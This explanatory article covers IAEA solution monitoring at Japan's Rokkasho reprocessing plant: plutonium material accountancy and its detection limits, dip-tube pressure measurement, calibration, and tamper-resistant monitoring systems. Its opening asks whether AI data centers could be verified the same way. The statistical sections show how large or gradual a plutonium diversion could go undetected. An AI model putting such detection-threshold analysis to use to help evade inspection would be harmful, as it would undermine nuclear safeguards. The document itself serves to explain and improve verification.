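# Solution monitoring at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, and whether AI data centers could be monitored in the same way

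## What are inspectors trying to detect in a reprocessing plant, and why is measuring the plutonium not enough?

Solution monitoring is the frequent, automatic measurement of the level, density and temperature of the liquid in a nuclear reprocessing plant's tanks. A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel in acid and separates out the plutonium, which can be used in reactor fuel or in bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use, and these checks are called safeguards. As part of them, the agency uses solution monitoring to find out whether a plant is running the way its operator declares. Its biggest effort of this kind is at Rokkasho, a village near the northern end of Japan's main island.

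Verifying an international agreement on artificial intelligence would pose a similar problem. Outsiders would have to confirm what the chips in a data center are doing without watching the operator in person, and automatic readings of power draw and utilization might let them do so. To judge whether Rokkasho is a good model for this, we need to know what the tank readings contribute there, and therefore why the obvious method, measuring the plutonium, is not enough.

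Rokkasho has not opened yet. Its operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, has processed spent fuel there only in test campaigns from 2006 to 2008 (Suzuki, *Rokkasho redux*, 2023). The company has postponed completion 27 times and now aims for the end of March 2027, but the prefecture's governor expects it to miss that date (Jiji Press, *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant*, 2026). By September 2026 the company had not announced another postponement, but the Nuclear Regulation Authority's record of its 592nd review meeting (2026) shows that it still had to file an amended application for approval of the plant's detailed design.

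### How spent fuel becomes a plutonium solution

Spent fuel arrives as assemblies, which are bundles of long metal tubes packed with ceramic uranium pellets. A few years in a reactor have turned a small part of the uranium into plutonium, roughly 8 kg in each tonne, and left highly radioactive waste products in the pellets. The plant separates the uranium, plutonium and waste. Because of the radiation, most of this work happens behind thick concrete, in cells that nobody enters once the plant is running.

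A machine shears the assemblies into short lengths, which drop into hot nitric acid. The acid dissolves the pellets but not the tubing, and the operator collects the leftover pieces of tubing (hulls) as waste. Filtering removes the fine grit from the shearing, and the liquid flows into the input accountability tank, a calibrated vessel where the operator measures the volume and draws samples for the laboratory. Multiplying the volume by the plutonium concentration gives the kilograms of plutonium. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes this as the first high-accuracy measurement in a reprocessing plant. The Japanese considered it important enough to build an exact copy of the tank at a demonstration facility before they installed the real one.

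Before the fuel reaches that tank, its plutonium content is only a calculation by the reactor operator. The gap between the calculated and measured figures, called the shipper-receiver difference, can be large. At Tokai, Japan's older and smaller reprocessing plant, it had added up to 206 kg by January 2003, nearly 3% of all the plutonium thought to have passed through, according to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005). A few months later, Japan revised the discrepancy down to 59 kg and attributed the rest to hulls (12 kg), liquid waste (106 kg) and radioactive decay (29 kg). Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, wondered how anyone had arrived at such precise figures, since plutonium in hulls and waste is the hardest to measure.

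The acid solution goes from the input tank to solvent extraction. In tall columns, it mixes with an oily solvent that takes up the uranium and plutonium and leaves most of the waste products behind. A chemical change then moves the plutonium back into a watery solution, separating it from the uranium. An evaporator boils this solution down, and the concentrate goes to a product tank, where the operator measures it again before it becomes powder for new fuel.

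Plutonium can be measured well at each end of the process, but not in the middle. The columns and the evaporator run continuously and can't be emptied for a measurement without stopping the plant. Some plutonium also always sits in pipes, pumps and separators where no instrument reaches it. Because the plutonium is in liquid, inspectors can't count it as separate items, the way they can count fuel assemblies and read their serial numbers at a power reactor.

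### Eight kilograms, soon enough to matter

Cipiti and Shoman's *New Approaches in Process Monitoring for Fuel Cycle Facilities* describes two IAEA goals at a plant like this. The first is to detect in time any diversion of nuclear material the state has declared, meaning its removal from its declared use. The second is to detect in time any production or processing the state has not declared.

The agency's diversion goal specifies an amount of material and a time limit. The amount is one significant quantity, which is the amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. Lyman gives the time limit as one month for separated plutonium and three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, where about two assemblies contain a significant quantity. Spent fuel allows more time because someone would still have to reprocess it to extract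 the plutonium. The agency may relax the time limits in states that have given it wider rights of access and where it has found no sign of undeclared material.

At full capacity, a significant quantity of plutonium (8 kg) would go through Rokkasho about every eleven hours. The plant can reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) summarizes the operator's plan for the plant's first years, in which 400 tonnes of fuel yield 3.2 tonnes of plutonium. At the same yield, 800 tonnes of fuel would produce 6.4 tonnes of plutonium a year. Japan's utilities have planned around a slightly higher figure for full capacity, about 6.6 tonnes, according to *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2023).

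Someone could divert eight kilograms of plutonium all at once (an abrupt diversion) or in small amounts over weeks or months (a protracted diversion). Which remedies work depends on the type of diversion.

### What the books can show

Material accountancy is bookkeeping with measurements. The operator takes one area of the plant and one period of time, and works out

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

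MUF is short for "material unaccounted for". Suppose an area starts the month with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 533 kg, ships 520 kg and ends with 205 kg. The MUF is 8 kg, which is enough for a bomb, and inspectors need to determine whether somebody has taken it.

Maybe. But all four numbers are measurements, and measurement errors alone will make the MUF come out above or below zero in a perfectly honest plant. The standard deviation of the MUF, written σ, gives the size of that scatter: with nothing missing, about two balances in three land within one σ of zero. If the four errors are independent of each other, their squares add up:

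σ² = σ²(opening) + σ²(receipts) + σ²(shipments) + σ²(closing)

Inspectors then need a rule for when to worry. Say they raise an alarm whenever the MUF passes some threshold, and they will put up with a false alarm in 5% of honest periods. With errors that follow the usual bell curve, the threshold then sits at 1.645σ. Now let some amount L really go missing. The MUF scatters around L instead of around zero, and for it to clear the threshold 95 times in 100, L has to lie a further 1.645σ above the threshold. Hence

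L = 3.29σ

If L is 8 kg, σ can be no more than about 2.4 kg, which is 0.04% of a year's throughput of 6,400 kg.

In 1990 the IAEA put the expected uncertainty of a material balance at a reprocessing plant at about 1%, and Lyman found that this figure still held in 2001. One percent of 6,400 kg is 64 kg, so the smallest loss that a yearly balance would catch with 95% probability is about 211 kg, or 26 significant quantities. A loss of 8 kg, one significant quantity, would set off the alarm with a probability of about 6.4%, compared with 5% when nothing is missing.

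Better instruments would help, but probably not enough. Cipiti and Shoman put the uncertainty of precision scales and of electromanometers, the pressure gauges that measure tank levels, at 0.1%. That is the uncertainty in the mass of the liquid, and measuring its plutonium concentration adds more error. Even if the amount of plutonium were known to 0.1% over the year, σ would be 6.4 kg and L would be 21 kg. Methods that infer the amount of plutonium from the radiation a material gives off, without sampling or chemical analysis, may be off by 5 to 10%. Laboratory analysis is more accurate, but Rokkasho needed so much of it that a laboratory was set up on the site.

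Measurement error grows with the size of the plant, but the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays the same. Ehinger and Johnson describe a small plant at Karlsruhe in Germany, which ran from 1971 to 1990 and produced around 300 kg of plutonium a year. A one percent measurement error would be 3 kg, which makes L about 10 kg, so an ordinary yearly balance would have come close to meeting the quantity goal there, though hardly within a month.

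### Closing the books more often

The measurement error on a year's throughput is much larger than 8 kg, but the error in each balance is smaller if the operator draws up balances more often, because less plutonium passes through each one. In near-real-time accountancy, the operator draws up a balance every few days or weeks while the plant runs, and inspectors test the results as a series. The table keeps the 1% error and assumes that the plant runs evenly all year and that the opening and closing inventories contain no error.

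| Balance period | Plutonium throughput | σ at 1% | Loss caught with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 6,400 kg | 64 kg | 211 kg |
| One month | 533 kg | 5.3 kg | 17.5 kg |
| Ten days | 175 kg | 1.8 kg | 5.8 kg |
| One week | 123 kg | 1.2 kg | 4.0 kg |

On these numbers, a ten-day balance meets the goal but a monthly one does not. Ehinger and Johnson report that inspectors at Rokkasho settled on checking the inventory about every ten days, though they did so because the plant's automatic sampling system cannot draw enough samples at once for a single monthly check.

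Unfortunately, this result depends heavily on the assumption about inventories. A running plant always has plutonium in its tanks and columns, and the error on that amount does not shrink when the accounting period is shortened. Suppose, for illustration, that the process holds 300 kg at each closing, known to 1%. The opening and closing errors are then 3 kg each and combine to 4.2 kg, well over the permitted 2.4 kg even if no plutonium has entered or left the process.

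The best way for the operator to get a more accurate figure is a physical inventory, in which staff clean out the equipment, measure everything and resolve anomalies. Lyman estimates that this takes about a week, so a plant that did it weekly would have no time to reprocess fuel. Near-real-time accountancy therefore has to estimate the inventory while liquid is moving through the plant. Ehinger and Johnson call it virtually impossible to sample and measure every location at the same moment. At Rokkasho, the operator has to calculate the contents of the extraction columns and the evaporator from process conditions, and they report that it built scale models of both to develop and test the formulas.

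Protracted losses are harder to detect than the abrupt ones discussed so far, and shorter periods help much less than the table suggests. The MUFs for the 52 weeks of a year add up to the MUF for the whole year, because each week's closing inventory is the next week's opening inventory and those terms cancel. Dividing the year into shorter periods therefore doesn't make the total more accurate. A loss of 8 kg spread evenly over the year is about 0.15 kg a week, too small to distinguish from measurement error when the weekly σ is at least 1.2 kg. Over the whole year, inspectors have to distinguish the 8 kg from the error that has accumulated by then.

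How much the error grows over a year depends on its kind. If a tank's calibration is off, the error has the same sign every week and adds up to the full 64 kg over 52 weeks. If the errors are purely random, they partly cancel, so σ for the year is 1.2 kg times the square root of 52, or about 9 kg, and L is 29 kg. That is much better than 211 kg but still more than three significant quantities. Real plants have both kinds of error and fall somewhere between these two cases.

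More frequent balances also produce more false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate on each of 36 independent ten-day balances, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is 84%. Inspectors would have to investigate each one, or raise the alarm threshold and lose some of the sensitivity they had gained from more frequent balances.

Statisticians have something better than judging each balance by itself. Page's test, which takes its name from the statistician E. S. Page, keeps a running score. Divide each period's MUF by its standard deviation and call the result x. The new score is

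S(new) = the larger of 0 and S(old) + x − k

and inspectors raise an alarm when S passes a limit h. The allowance k pulls the score back toward zero when the balances merely scatter, while a string of balances that all come out somewhat high pushes it up. With k at 0.5, five periods in a row at x = 1.2 would bring the score from zero to 3.5, although none of the five would have reached the single-balance threshold of 1.645. The designers choose h so that false alarms over a whole year stay tolerably rare. They also have to transform the series first, because a mistake in one closing inventory returns with the opposite sign in the next balance, and the test needs values that are independent of one another. A sequential test of this sort gets more out of the data when a loss goes on for some weeks. The thinner the loss, the longer the test takes. And no choice of k and h disposes of a bad calibration,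 which can look exactly like a steady loss, or can cover one up.

### The argument that large plants cannot meet the goal

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the case against accountancy in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington group. Lyman, who examined fifteen years later whether the argument still held, retells it. At a plant the size of Rokkasho, which was then still being planned, 8 kg is about 0.1% of the plutonium handled in a year, while the measurement error is about 1%. Inspectors therefore cannot tell from an 8 kg shortfall whether any plutonium is missing. Using the formula above, Miller calculated that the smallest loss a yearly balance could reliably detect was 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities. His figure implies a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year. The operator's current plan points to 6.4 tonnes,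 which gives 211 kg, still far more than 8 kg.

The 246 kg is the size of loss that would set off the inspectors' alarm 95 times in 100. Lyman describes it as the amount a diversion would have to exceed before inspectors could be 95% sure that the shortfall was not a measurement error. Strictly, a measured shortfall of half that, 123 kg, would be enough to set off the alarm. A diverter who took 123 kg would have an even chance of setting it off, which is some deterrent, but a weak one.

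Miller's argument also assumes that the detection goals are the proper standard of performance, so safeguards that cannot detect 8 kg are not effective. This premise is easier to dispute than his arithmetic. The IAEA had acknowledged that its accountancy could not meet the 8 kg goal in practice, and had worked to a looser one based on what measurements at a given plant could detect. The agency dropped the looser goal from its criteria in 1991. Some people took this as a tightening of standards, but Lyman suspected that the agency was hiding an embarrassment. His suspicion is understandable, since the measurements had not improved, but he offers no direct evidence of the agency's motive.

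Miller said what would change his mind: smaller measurement errors in the chemical process, weekly near-real-time accountancy, and better measurement of the plutonium in waste. Lyman reviewed these in 2005 and found little progress. The expected error was still 1%. Miller had shown that weekly balances could in principle detect an abrupt loss of 8 kg, but they depended on in-process measurements of doubtful quality. New instruments for measuring waste worked well on pure, well-characterized material, but waste is seldom like that.

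His most telling case history concerns a Japanese plutonium fuel plant whose books failed to balance. Powder stuck to the inside of the equipment, and by 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kg. The instrument used to measure the stuck powder had an uncertainty of about 15%, so even if all 69 kg was still in the equipment, the IAEA could not exclude, at 95% confidence, that 8 kg had left the building. The agency wanted the operator to cut the equipment open, but the operator resisted. The dispute became public in 1994. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning out and replacing equipment, and in November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg. A goal of detecting a diversion within one month means little if resolving a discrepancy takes two years. This plant handled powder, though, and liquids are easier to drain and measure.

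The people who worked on safeguards for Rokkasho did not dispute the arithmetic. Ehinger and Johnson write that it was "always recognized" that the available measurements were too insensitive and unreliable to detect statistically the diversion of a significant quantity, or the misuse of a plant this big. They explain that the agency therefore planned further measures to show that the plant was operating as declared. Inspectors would take random samples, visit at short notice, check operating records, watch with cameras, and follow the solutions from tank to tank with a dedicated measurement system. The idea was not added in response to Miller's paper. An international forum of more than 50 experts, which met between 1988 and 1992 to work out how to safeguard such a plant, recommended unattended process monitoring alongside near-real-time accountancy.

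This is a good answer to the claim that nobody had noticed the problem, but only a partial answer to Miller. It drops the premise that accountancy has to meet the goal by itself, which seems right, since other methods can help. But the goal was to detect 8 kg with a stated probability, and the added measures offer "assurance" instead of a number. Lyman remarked in 2005 that no report he had seen on the Rokkasho safeguards claimed that they would meet the detection goals. He was writing a draft and had not yet done his full review of the plant, and the absence of a claim is weak evidence. Still, Ehinger and Johnson could have made the claim four years later, and they wrote instead that the plant's throughput had challenged the ability of existing technology to meet the goals.

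Lyman's other, more awkward objection is that the Rokkasho approach relies on cooperation, while safeguards are meant to work even when the state does not cooperate. Members of the team that developed the approach had named open and full cooperation between the agency, the state and the operator as the most important factor in its success.

The best evidence of how this works in practice comes from an accident. In 2005, staff at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant at Sellafield, found that a feed pipe to one of the plant's two accountancy tanks had been leaking. By the time they confirmed the leak, 83 cubic meters of dissolved fuel had escaped, containing about 190 kg of plutonium by Lyman's account. That is about 24 significant quantities, and slightly less than the 211 kg that a yearly balance at Rokkasho could be expected to detect. The plant's safeguards department noticed the first sign,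 an odd shipper-receiver difference, eight months after the leak began. Four years earlier, the operator and the European inspectorate had told an IAEA symposium that near-real-time accountancy at Thorp was "fully operational".

Lyman calls that claim a bluff. The operator was milder in its own review of the accident. It said the accountancy system was meant to calculate overall balances, not to track material in near real time, and it recommended a tracking system that would promptly reveal a leak or a misdirected transfer. The loss continued for months even though nobody at Thorp was trying to hide anything. Part of the liquid that left one vessel never reached the next. Inspectors can detect such a loss without analyzing the plutonium if they compare the volume sent with the volume received after every transfer and can measure both accurately enough.

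## How does air bubbling through a tube measure the volume and density of a liquid?

Reprocessing plants use air to measure how much liquid is in a tank. The air flows slowly down an open pipe, called a dip tube, and bubbles out at the lower end. It has to push against the weight of the liquid above, so the deeper the end of the tube is below the surface, the higher the air pressure has to be. A gauge on the air line measures this back pressure.

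The method suits a sealed radioactive cell because the dip tube is only a steel pipe, with no electronics or optics that heat, acid and radiation could damage. The gauge can sit in a room outside, where staff can test or replace it. *Bubbler-Probe Manometry in Nuclear Process Tank Measurements* (Suda, 1990) reported that operators had used bubbling tubes in highly radioactive tanks for over forty years and routinely measured volumes to better than 0.1%.

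One of the most detailed records comes from a small facility at Tokai that turns plutonium solution from the old reprocessing plant there into powder for fuel. *Volume Measurement System for Plutonium Nitrate Solution and its Uncertainty* (Hosoma, 2010) describes more than fifteen years of measurements on the facility's tanks. The tank that receives the plutonium is in a basement cell, and its gauges are about 11 m higher, on the second floor. Air flows down each tube at only 6 or 7 liters an hour, which makes about one bubble a second.

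### Three tubes and four formulas

One tube is not enough, because a deep, light liquid can produce the same pressure as a shallow, heavy one. The air above the liquid also exerts pressure. At Tokai this pressure is about 0.5 kPa lower than in the room with the gauges, and ignoring the difference would make the measured level of a typical plutonium solution wrong by nearly 4 cm.

The tank therefore has three tubes. The deep tube ends near the floor of the tank, and the shallow tube ends a fixed distance above it, still in the liquid. The vapor tube ends in the air space at the top. Between the ends of the deep and shallow tubes lies a layer of liquid of known height, and the difference between their pressures gives its density:

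ρ = (P(deep) − P(shallow)) / (g × S)

Here ρ is the density, g is the acceleration due to gravity and S is the vertical distance between the two ends. With the density, the height H of the liquid above the end of the deep tube follows:

H = (P(deep) − P(vapor)) / (ρ × g)

A calibration curve F, specific to each tank, converts the height into a volume, and multiplying by the density gives the mass of the solution:

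V = F(H)

M = V × ρ

Suppose the submerged tubes end 0.25 m apart and their pressures differ by 3,432 pascals (Pa). Dividing 3,432 by 9.81 × 0.25 gives a density of 1,400 kg per cubic meter. If the deep tube's pressure is 20,600 Pa above the vapor tube's, the level is 20,600 / (1,400 × 9.81), or 1.50 m.

An error of a given size in pascals affects the calculated level more when it is in the smaller pressure difference. Substituting the first formula into the second gives the level as S times the ratio of the two differences, so the same percentage error in either one changes the result by the same amount. An error of 2 Pa, the limit that Hosoma's team set itself, is 0.01% of 20,600 Pa and changes the level by 0.15 mm, but it is 0.06% of 3,432 Pa and changes the level by 0.9 mm.

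Density also can't be measured when the tank is nearly empty. Once the liquid drops below the end of the shallow tube, that tube and the vapor tube are both in air, and the two pressure differences become equal. The computer at Tokai detects this and keeps calculating the level with the last good density.

### Turning a level into a volume

Real tanks have sloping floors and internal pipes that take up space, so nobody can calculate the volume reliably from the drawings. Staff instead have to pour in known amounts of liquid and record the pressures.

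Staff at Tokai did this in 1982, before any plutonium arrived. They and the inspectors first looked through a hole in the top of the tank to confirm that it was empty. Staff then pumped in water from pots, which they weighed before and after on a balance accurate to about 10 grams. They disconnected the pump's cable and hose for every weighing, because a hanging cable would have changed the result. After each addition, they waited for the last drops to run down the floor of the tank before measuring the pressures and the temperature. They filled the tank three times this way and fitted curves to the results. At the nominal level, where the tank holds 300 liters, the fitting error was less than 0.04 liters.

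The same exercise gives S, the distance between the ends of the tubes. Because the density of water is accurately known, staff can solve the density formula for S. But the pressure difference in water was only about 2,000 Pa, so an error of 2 Pa would be 0.1% of it. Hosoma estimated that this measurement accounted for about three-quarters of the uncertainty in later volumes. Averaging later measurements does not reduce the error, because they all use the same S.

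The method is much less accurate without calibration. Idaho National Laboratory (INL) tested a single-tube version that needs no calibration, and it measured density to within 1%. For a calibrated tank, the ISO standard *Nuclear fuel technology* (2008) gives an achievable accuracy of 0.02% to 0.03%.

Repeating a calibration is harder once the tank has held plutonium. Pure water can make the remaining plutonium form polymers, so staff at Tokai use dilute nitric acid. They can't clean the tank as thoroughly as before, and the work creates liquid waste and interrupts production. Their yearly checks found a trend of about 0.05% in the volume, which is within the measurement uncertainty. Hosoma thought corrosion might have removed 10 to 30 micrometers of metal from the tank walls.

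### Errors and corrections

Measuring to an accuracy of 0.1% requires accounting for effects that an ordinary factory could ignore. Hosoma estimated five of these effects for the tank at Tokai.

| Source of error | Typical size | Treatment at Tokai |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid expands when warm | 0.42% for a 6 °C difference between tank and laboratory | Corrected from the two measured densities |
| Air in the tubes has weight | 0.13% with the gauge 11 m above the tank | Corrected by formula |
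| Tank expands when warm | 0.08% for 16 °C above calibration temperature | Left to cancel partly against the bubble effect |
| Bubbles need extra pressure | 0.05% | Left to cancel partly against the tank's expansion |
| Air meets friction in the tubes | 0.001% | Ignored |

The largest error appears when staff combine the volume with a laboratory result. The solution expands by about 0.07% per degree, so a liter in a warmer tank contains slightly less plutonium than a liter measured in the laboratory. Staff correct the laboratory's grams-per-liter figure with the ratio of the density in the tank to the density in the laboratory. If the laboratory reports grams of plutonium per kilogram of solution instead, they can multiply by the solution's mass without correcting for temperature.

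The weight of the air affects the reading because the gauges are so far above the tank. Air in the deep tube is under more pressure than air in the vapor tube, so it is denser and loses slightly more pressure on the way up. The gauge therefore measures a smaller pressure difference than the one at the bottom of the tubes.

As each bubble grows and breaks away, the pressure at the end of the tube varies between about 10 and 60 Pa above that of the liquid. To smooth out this variation, the Tokai team put an injection needle and a one-liter air tank in the line and averaged the readings over several seconds. Calibration would cancel the excess pressure if it were constant, but a bubble in plutonium solution needs about 8 Pa more than one in water. Hosoma, Aritomi and Kawa (2000) developed a way to estimate the excess. The excess pressure makes the volume look too large, while the expansion of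 the tank makes it look too small, so over half of the expansion error cancels. This cancellation depends on the temperature, and in 2010 the facility was planning to correct both effects separately before it received hotter solutions.

Some errors come from the plant's operation. A transfer never quite empties a tank, and at Tokai the liquid left behind, called the heel, contains a few hundred grams of plutonium. Staff have to measure the heel and subtract it from the next batch, or they would count that plutonium twice. Solids also build up inside the tubes just above the end, although the air passes through a humidifier first, and the readings then drift over several hours. Staff clear the tubes with nitric acid and sharp bursts of air, but Hosoma reports that the clogging tends to come back.

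### Why mass is steadier than volume

Radiation from plutonium splits water and releases hydrogen, which could build up to a dangerous level. The operator therefore has to keep the solution circulating almost all the time, stopping only briefly for accurate measurements. According to *Accurate Measurement of Plutonium Nitrate Solution*, a short account from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, circulation makes the measured volume about 0.2% too low, or about 0.6 liters in a 300-liter tank.

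Hosoma traced this mainly to the shallow tube. Liquid flowing past its end seems to help bubbles break away, which slightly lowers the pressure there. The deep tube ends in nearly still liquid, so its pressure barely changes. The pressure difference between the tubes therefore rises by about 5 Pa, which raises the calculated density. With nearly the same pressure at the deep tube, a higher density gives a lower calculated level.

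Mass avoids the problem almost completely. In a tank with straight walls and a cross-section A, the volume is A × H, and the density cancels out of the formula for mass:

M = A × (P(deep) − P(vapor)) / g

The calculated mass does not depend on the shallow tube's reading. In the earlier example, with a cross-section of one square meter, adding 5 Pa to the smaller pressure difference lowers the calculated volume by about 2 liters but leaves the mass at 2,100 kg.

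Mass also stays the same when the liquid warms and expands. In one record from Tokai, a temperature change of 0.6 °C changed the volume by about 0.1 liters, roughly as much as the tank loses to evaporation in a day, so the two effects are easy to confuse on a graph of volume. A graph of mass shows only the evaporation, as a slow, steady decline, and any other loss of liquid would stand out from it. However, this is the mass of the whole solution, and the pressure measurements cannot determine how much of it is plutonium.

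### Keeping the gauges honest for fifteen years

An inspector who monitors a tank for months needs to know that a slow change in the readings comes from the tank rather than the gauge. The gauges at Tokai contain a quartz crystal that vibrates about 40,000 times a second. Pressure squeezes the crystal and changes its frequency, which electronics can measure very precisely.

Temperature also changes the frequency, so the team kept the gauges in a water bath held within 1 °C. Automatic valves regularly disconnected each gauge from the tank to reset its zero. About once a month, staff checked each gauge against known pressures from a dead-weight tester, in which certified weights rest on a piston. In 108 of these checks from 1989 on, the average error at each test pressure stayed below about 0.5 Pa. The scatter ranged from 0.7 Pa at the lowest pressure to 1.9 Pa at the highest.

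Most of the gauges also lasted, with five of the eight still working normally after more than fifteen years. One failed in 2000 after seven years and another in 2008 after fifteen. After the 2008 failure, staff looked back through the monthly checks and found that the gauge's frequency at zero pressure had shifted before it failed. They saw a weaker shift in a 24-year-old gauge and replaced it as a precaution.

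Hosoma helped to build this system, so he is not a neutral judge of it. But inspectors shared the calibration results, and staff also checked the tank's density readings against laboratory measurements of samples, which did not depend on the gauges. In 49 comparisons, the two densities differed by 0.0005 g per cubic centimeter on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002, or 0.14% of the density. The known errors would have produced a standard deviation of 0.11%. Hosoma suspected that small deposits forming on the tubes and falling off caused the rest.

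He put the overall uncertainty in volume at less than 0.074% for errors that persist from one batch to the next and 0.13% for errors that vary at random. Persistent errors matter more in the long run. By the end of 2009 the tank had received 6.4 tonnes of plutonium in 124 transfers. A persistent error of 0.074% would add up to 4.7 kg over those transfers, while the random errors would mostly cancel and leave about 0.7 kg.

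### What 0.05% means at Rokkasho

Ehinger and Johnson report that the precision instruments on Rokkasho's most important vessels reached a volume uncertainty of ±0.05% during commissioning. The equivalent uncertainty in grams depends on how concentrated the solution is.

The dissolved fuel that leaked at Thorp contained about 2.3 g of plutonium per liter. In a tank holding 10 cubic meters of such a solution, 0.05% of the volume is 5 liters, which contains about 11 g of plutonium. The purified solution at Tokai is far more concentrated. A normal batch contains 55 kg of plutonium, or about 180 g per liter if it fills the tank to its nominal 300 liters. In that tank, 0.05% of the volume is 0.15 liters, which contains about 28 g.

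Both amounts are tiny compared with 8 kg. Over a year at full capacity, though, a persistent error of 0.05% in measuring the 6,400 kg passing through Rokkasho would add up to 3.2 kg. That is more than the 2.4 kg of error acceptable in a yearly balance, even without the laboratory's errors. Precise tank readings are therefore much better for detecting a few liters missing on one day than for balancing the plant's accounts over a year.

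The 0.05% figure also comes from commissioning and may not hold after years of use. Corrosion and deposits that developed while the plant was running account for a good part of Hosoma's larger figures. The ISO method works properly only in clear, well-mixed liquid at an even temperature. Purified plutonium solution comes close to this, but freshly dissolved fuel can still contain fine solids after filtering, so the method is harder to apply in the input tank.

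### Calibrating Rokkasho's tanks

Rokkasho has hundreds of vessels that the operator had to calibrate. The IAEA examined their designs and concluded that slightly fewer than 100 mattered for safeguards. It could not give all of them the same attention, so it used three grades of scrutiny:

- For the less important vessels, the agency took the operator's calibration data and worked out its own equations.
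- For more important vessels, inspectors watched at least one calibration run and recorded the data independently.
- For the most important vessels, inspectors fully inspected three runs.

This was a sensible use of limited time, but some of the agency's volumes depend on data that only the operator collected. Even so, Ehinger and Johnson call the work "cumbersome, slow, and resource intensive".

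Checking the calibration later will be difficult because, in many cases, the equipment used for it stood inside cells that would be closed during operation. Liquid for future checks will have to be sent in from accessible corridors, through pipes that the first calibration may not have used. If the results differ, inspectors will have to work out whether the tank has changed or some liquid stayed behind in the pipes. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Reprocessing Plants* (2019) suggests that designers of new plants install permanent calibration systems from the start.

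The most serious fault was in the input accountability tank. Its designers had put sheaths around the dip tubes to hold them steady during mixing. During cold commissioning, when the plant ran without nuclear material, air from the bubbles collected under the sheaths and the gauges gave false pressure readings. The formulas are valid only if liquid surrounds the end of each tube. If air fills that space, the gauge measures the pressure at the lower edge of the air pocket, which may be at a different depth from the end of the tube.

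At the IAEA's request, the operator cut the sheaths away, which took a lot of time and money. Better electronics would not have helped, because the pressure reaching the gauge was itself wrong. Ehinger and Johnson do not explain why the full-size copy of the tank had not exposed the problem. Fortunately, the repair was made before any spent fuel had passed through. After that, it would have meant working on a highly radioactive tank in a closed cell.

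## What is installed at Rokkasho, and how do inspectors know the readings are true?

The IAEA first inspected a reprocessing plant in 1969, at West Valley in New York State. Its inspectors had no instruments of their own. They watched the operator's staff take the important measurements and recorded the operator's gauge readings. Ehinger and Johnson trace this routine to the plant's customers, the electricity companies. Each reprocessing contract's settlement depended on the measurements, so the companies sent agents to watch, and in later years the agents also sent samples to their own laboratories.

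An inspector who copies down a gauge reading can tell if the operator changes it later, but not whether the gauge was right. The same problem applies to Rokkasho's monitoring system, which covers more than 90 vessels, mostly unattended.

### From paper charts to sealed cabinets

Inspectors first tried solution monitoring at Karlsruhe. Recorders there plotted the tank readings on strips of paper, and inspectors copied events by hand from the charts of 25 selected tanks. They used these notes several times to resolve a discrepancy or confirm the operator's account.

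The inspectors had no technical proof that the charts were genuine. Ehinger and Johnson argue that faking them would have taken great effort, because the operator would have had to coordinate several recorders by hand. They also found the old plant easier to inspect than its successors, because inspectors could see from the lines on the paper whether part of the process was running, while at later plants they had to search a database. Their point about faking is fair for a small plant, but the protection came from the labor of working on paper, so digital records need a different kind of protection.

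The Tokai plant opened in 1978, and the United States organized technology trials there to help the IAEA. Electronic pressure gauges replaced water manometers, which show pressure by the height of a column of water. The trials also produced an early monitoring system. *Development and Installation of Solution Measurement and Monitoring System (SMMS) at TRP* (Satoh, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2001) describes that system as impractical for inspections because it collected too much data, including signals from valves opening and closing, and gave inspectors more of the operator's know-how than they needed.

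After the first system revealed too much, engineers developed a second between 1982 and 1989 that measured only levels, densities and temperatures. It ran as a demonstration until 1998 but never became official inspection equipment, because the IAEA had not authenticated the system or its data.

The third system, which the operator installed in 1999, covered ten vessels: the input and output accountability tanks, seven storage tanks that could hold up to 1,000 kg of plutonium between them, and a small pot for taking samples. Eight precision gauges took a reading about every 1.25 seconds. At the storage tanks, switches connected the gauges to three or four tanks in turn, which saved money and calibration work. The accountability tanks had no such switches, so their measurements were closer to continuous. A computer averaged the readings and stored a result for every tank every 30 seconds.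 Inspectors could see the latest results from an office outside the radiation-controlled area.

The designers also had to convince the IAEA that nobody could tamper with the system unnoticed. Almost all of the equipment stood in cabinets that both the IAEA and the Japanese government's inspectors had sealed, and opening a door set off an alarm. Fiber-optic cable, which is hard to cut and rejoin, connected the cabinets, and the system monitored the cable for breaks.

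Laying the cables took several days, and inspectors could not guard them every night. They left this work until the end of the installation and sent a steady light through each finished cable to a sensor and a recorder under IAEA seal at the far end. The recorded brightness stayed the same until the system started up and began monitoring the cables itself, so the inspectors could conclude that nobody had disturbed them. Safeguards specialists call this continuity of knowledge. After inspectors verify something, they need to have reason to believe at all times that it has not changed.

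In June 2001 the system was still on trial, and Satoh and colleagues expected inspectors to start using it after a few more months of continuous running. JAEA's *Contributions to Safeguards and Further Efficiency* lists it among the improvements that prepared Tokai for random inspections at short notice. The software for evaluating the data developed more slowly. Ehinger and Johnson report that inspectors at Tokai did much of the early analysis by looking at simple graphs and relying on their experience.

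### From the tank to the inspectors' office

Rokkasho has about nine times as many monitored vessels as Tokai had in 1999. Its Solution Measurement and Monitoring System (SMMS) has two parts, which differ mainly in who owns the instruments.

| | SMMS-1 | SMMS-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vessels | The 12 most important in the main process | About 80 others |
| Instruments | High-precision pressure gauges | Mainly industrial pressure gauges, with temperature sensors and neutron detectors |
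| Owner of the instruments | IAEA | Operator |
| Source of the inspectors' reading | IAEA gauges on the operator's dip tubes | A copy of the signal from the operator's sensor |
| Users | IAEA and Japanese inspectors | IAEA, Japanese inspectors and operator |

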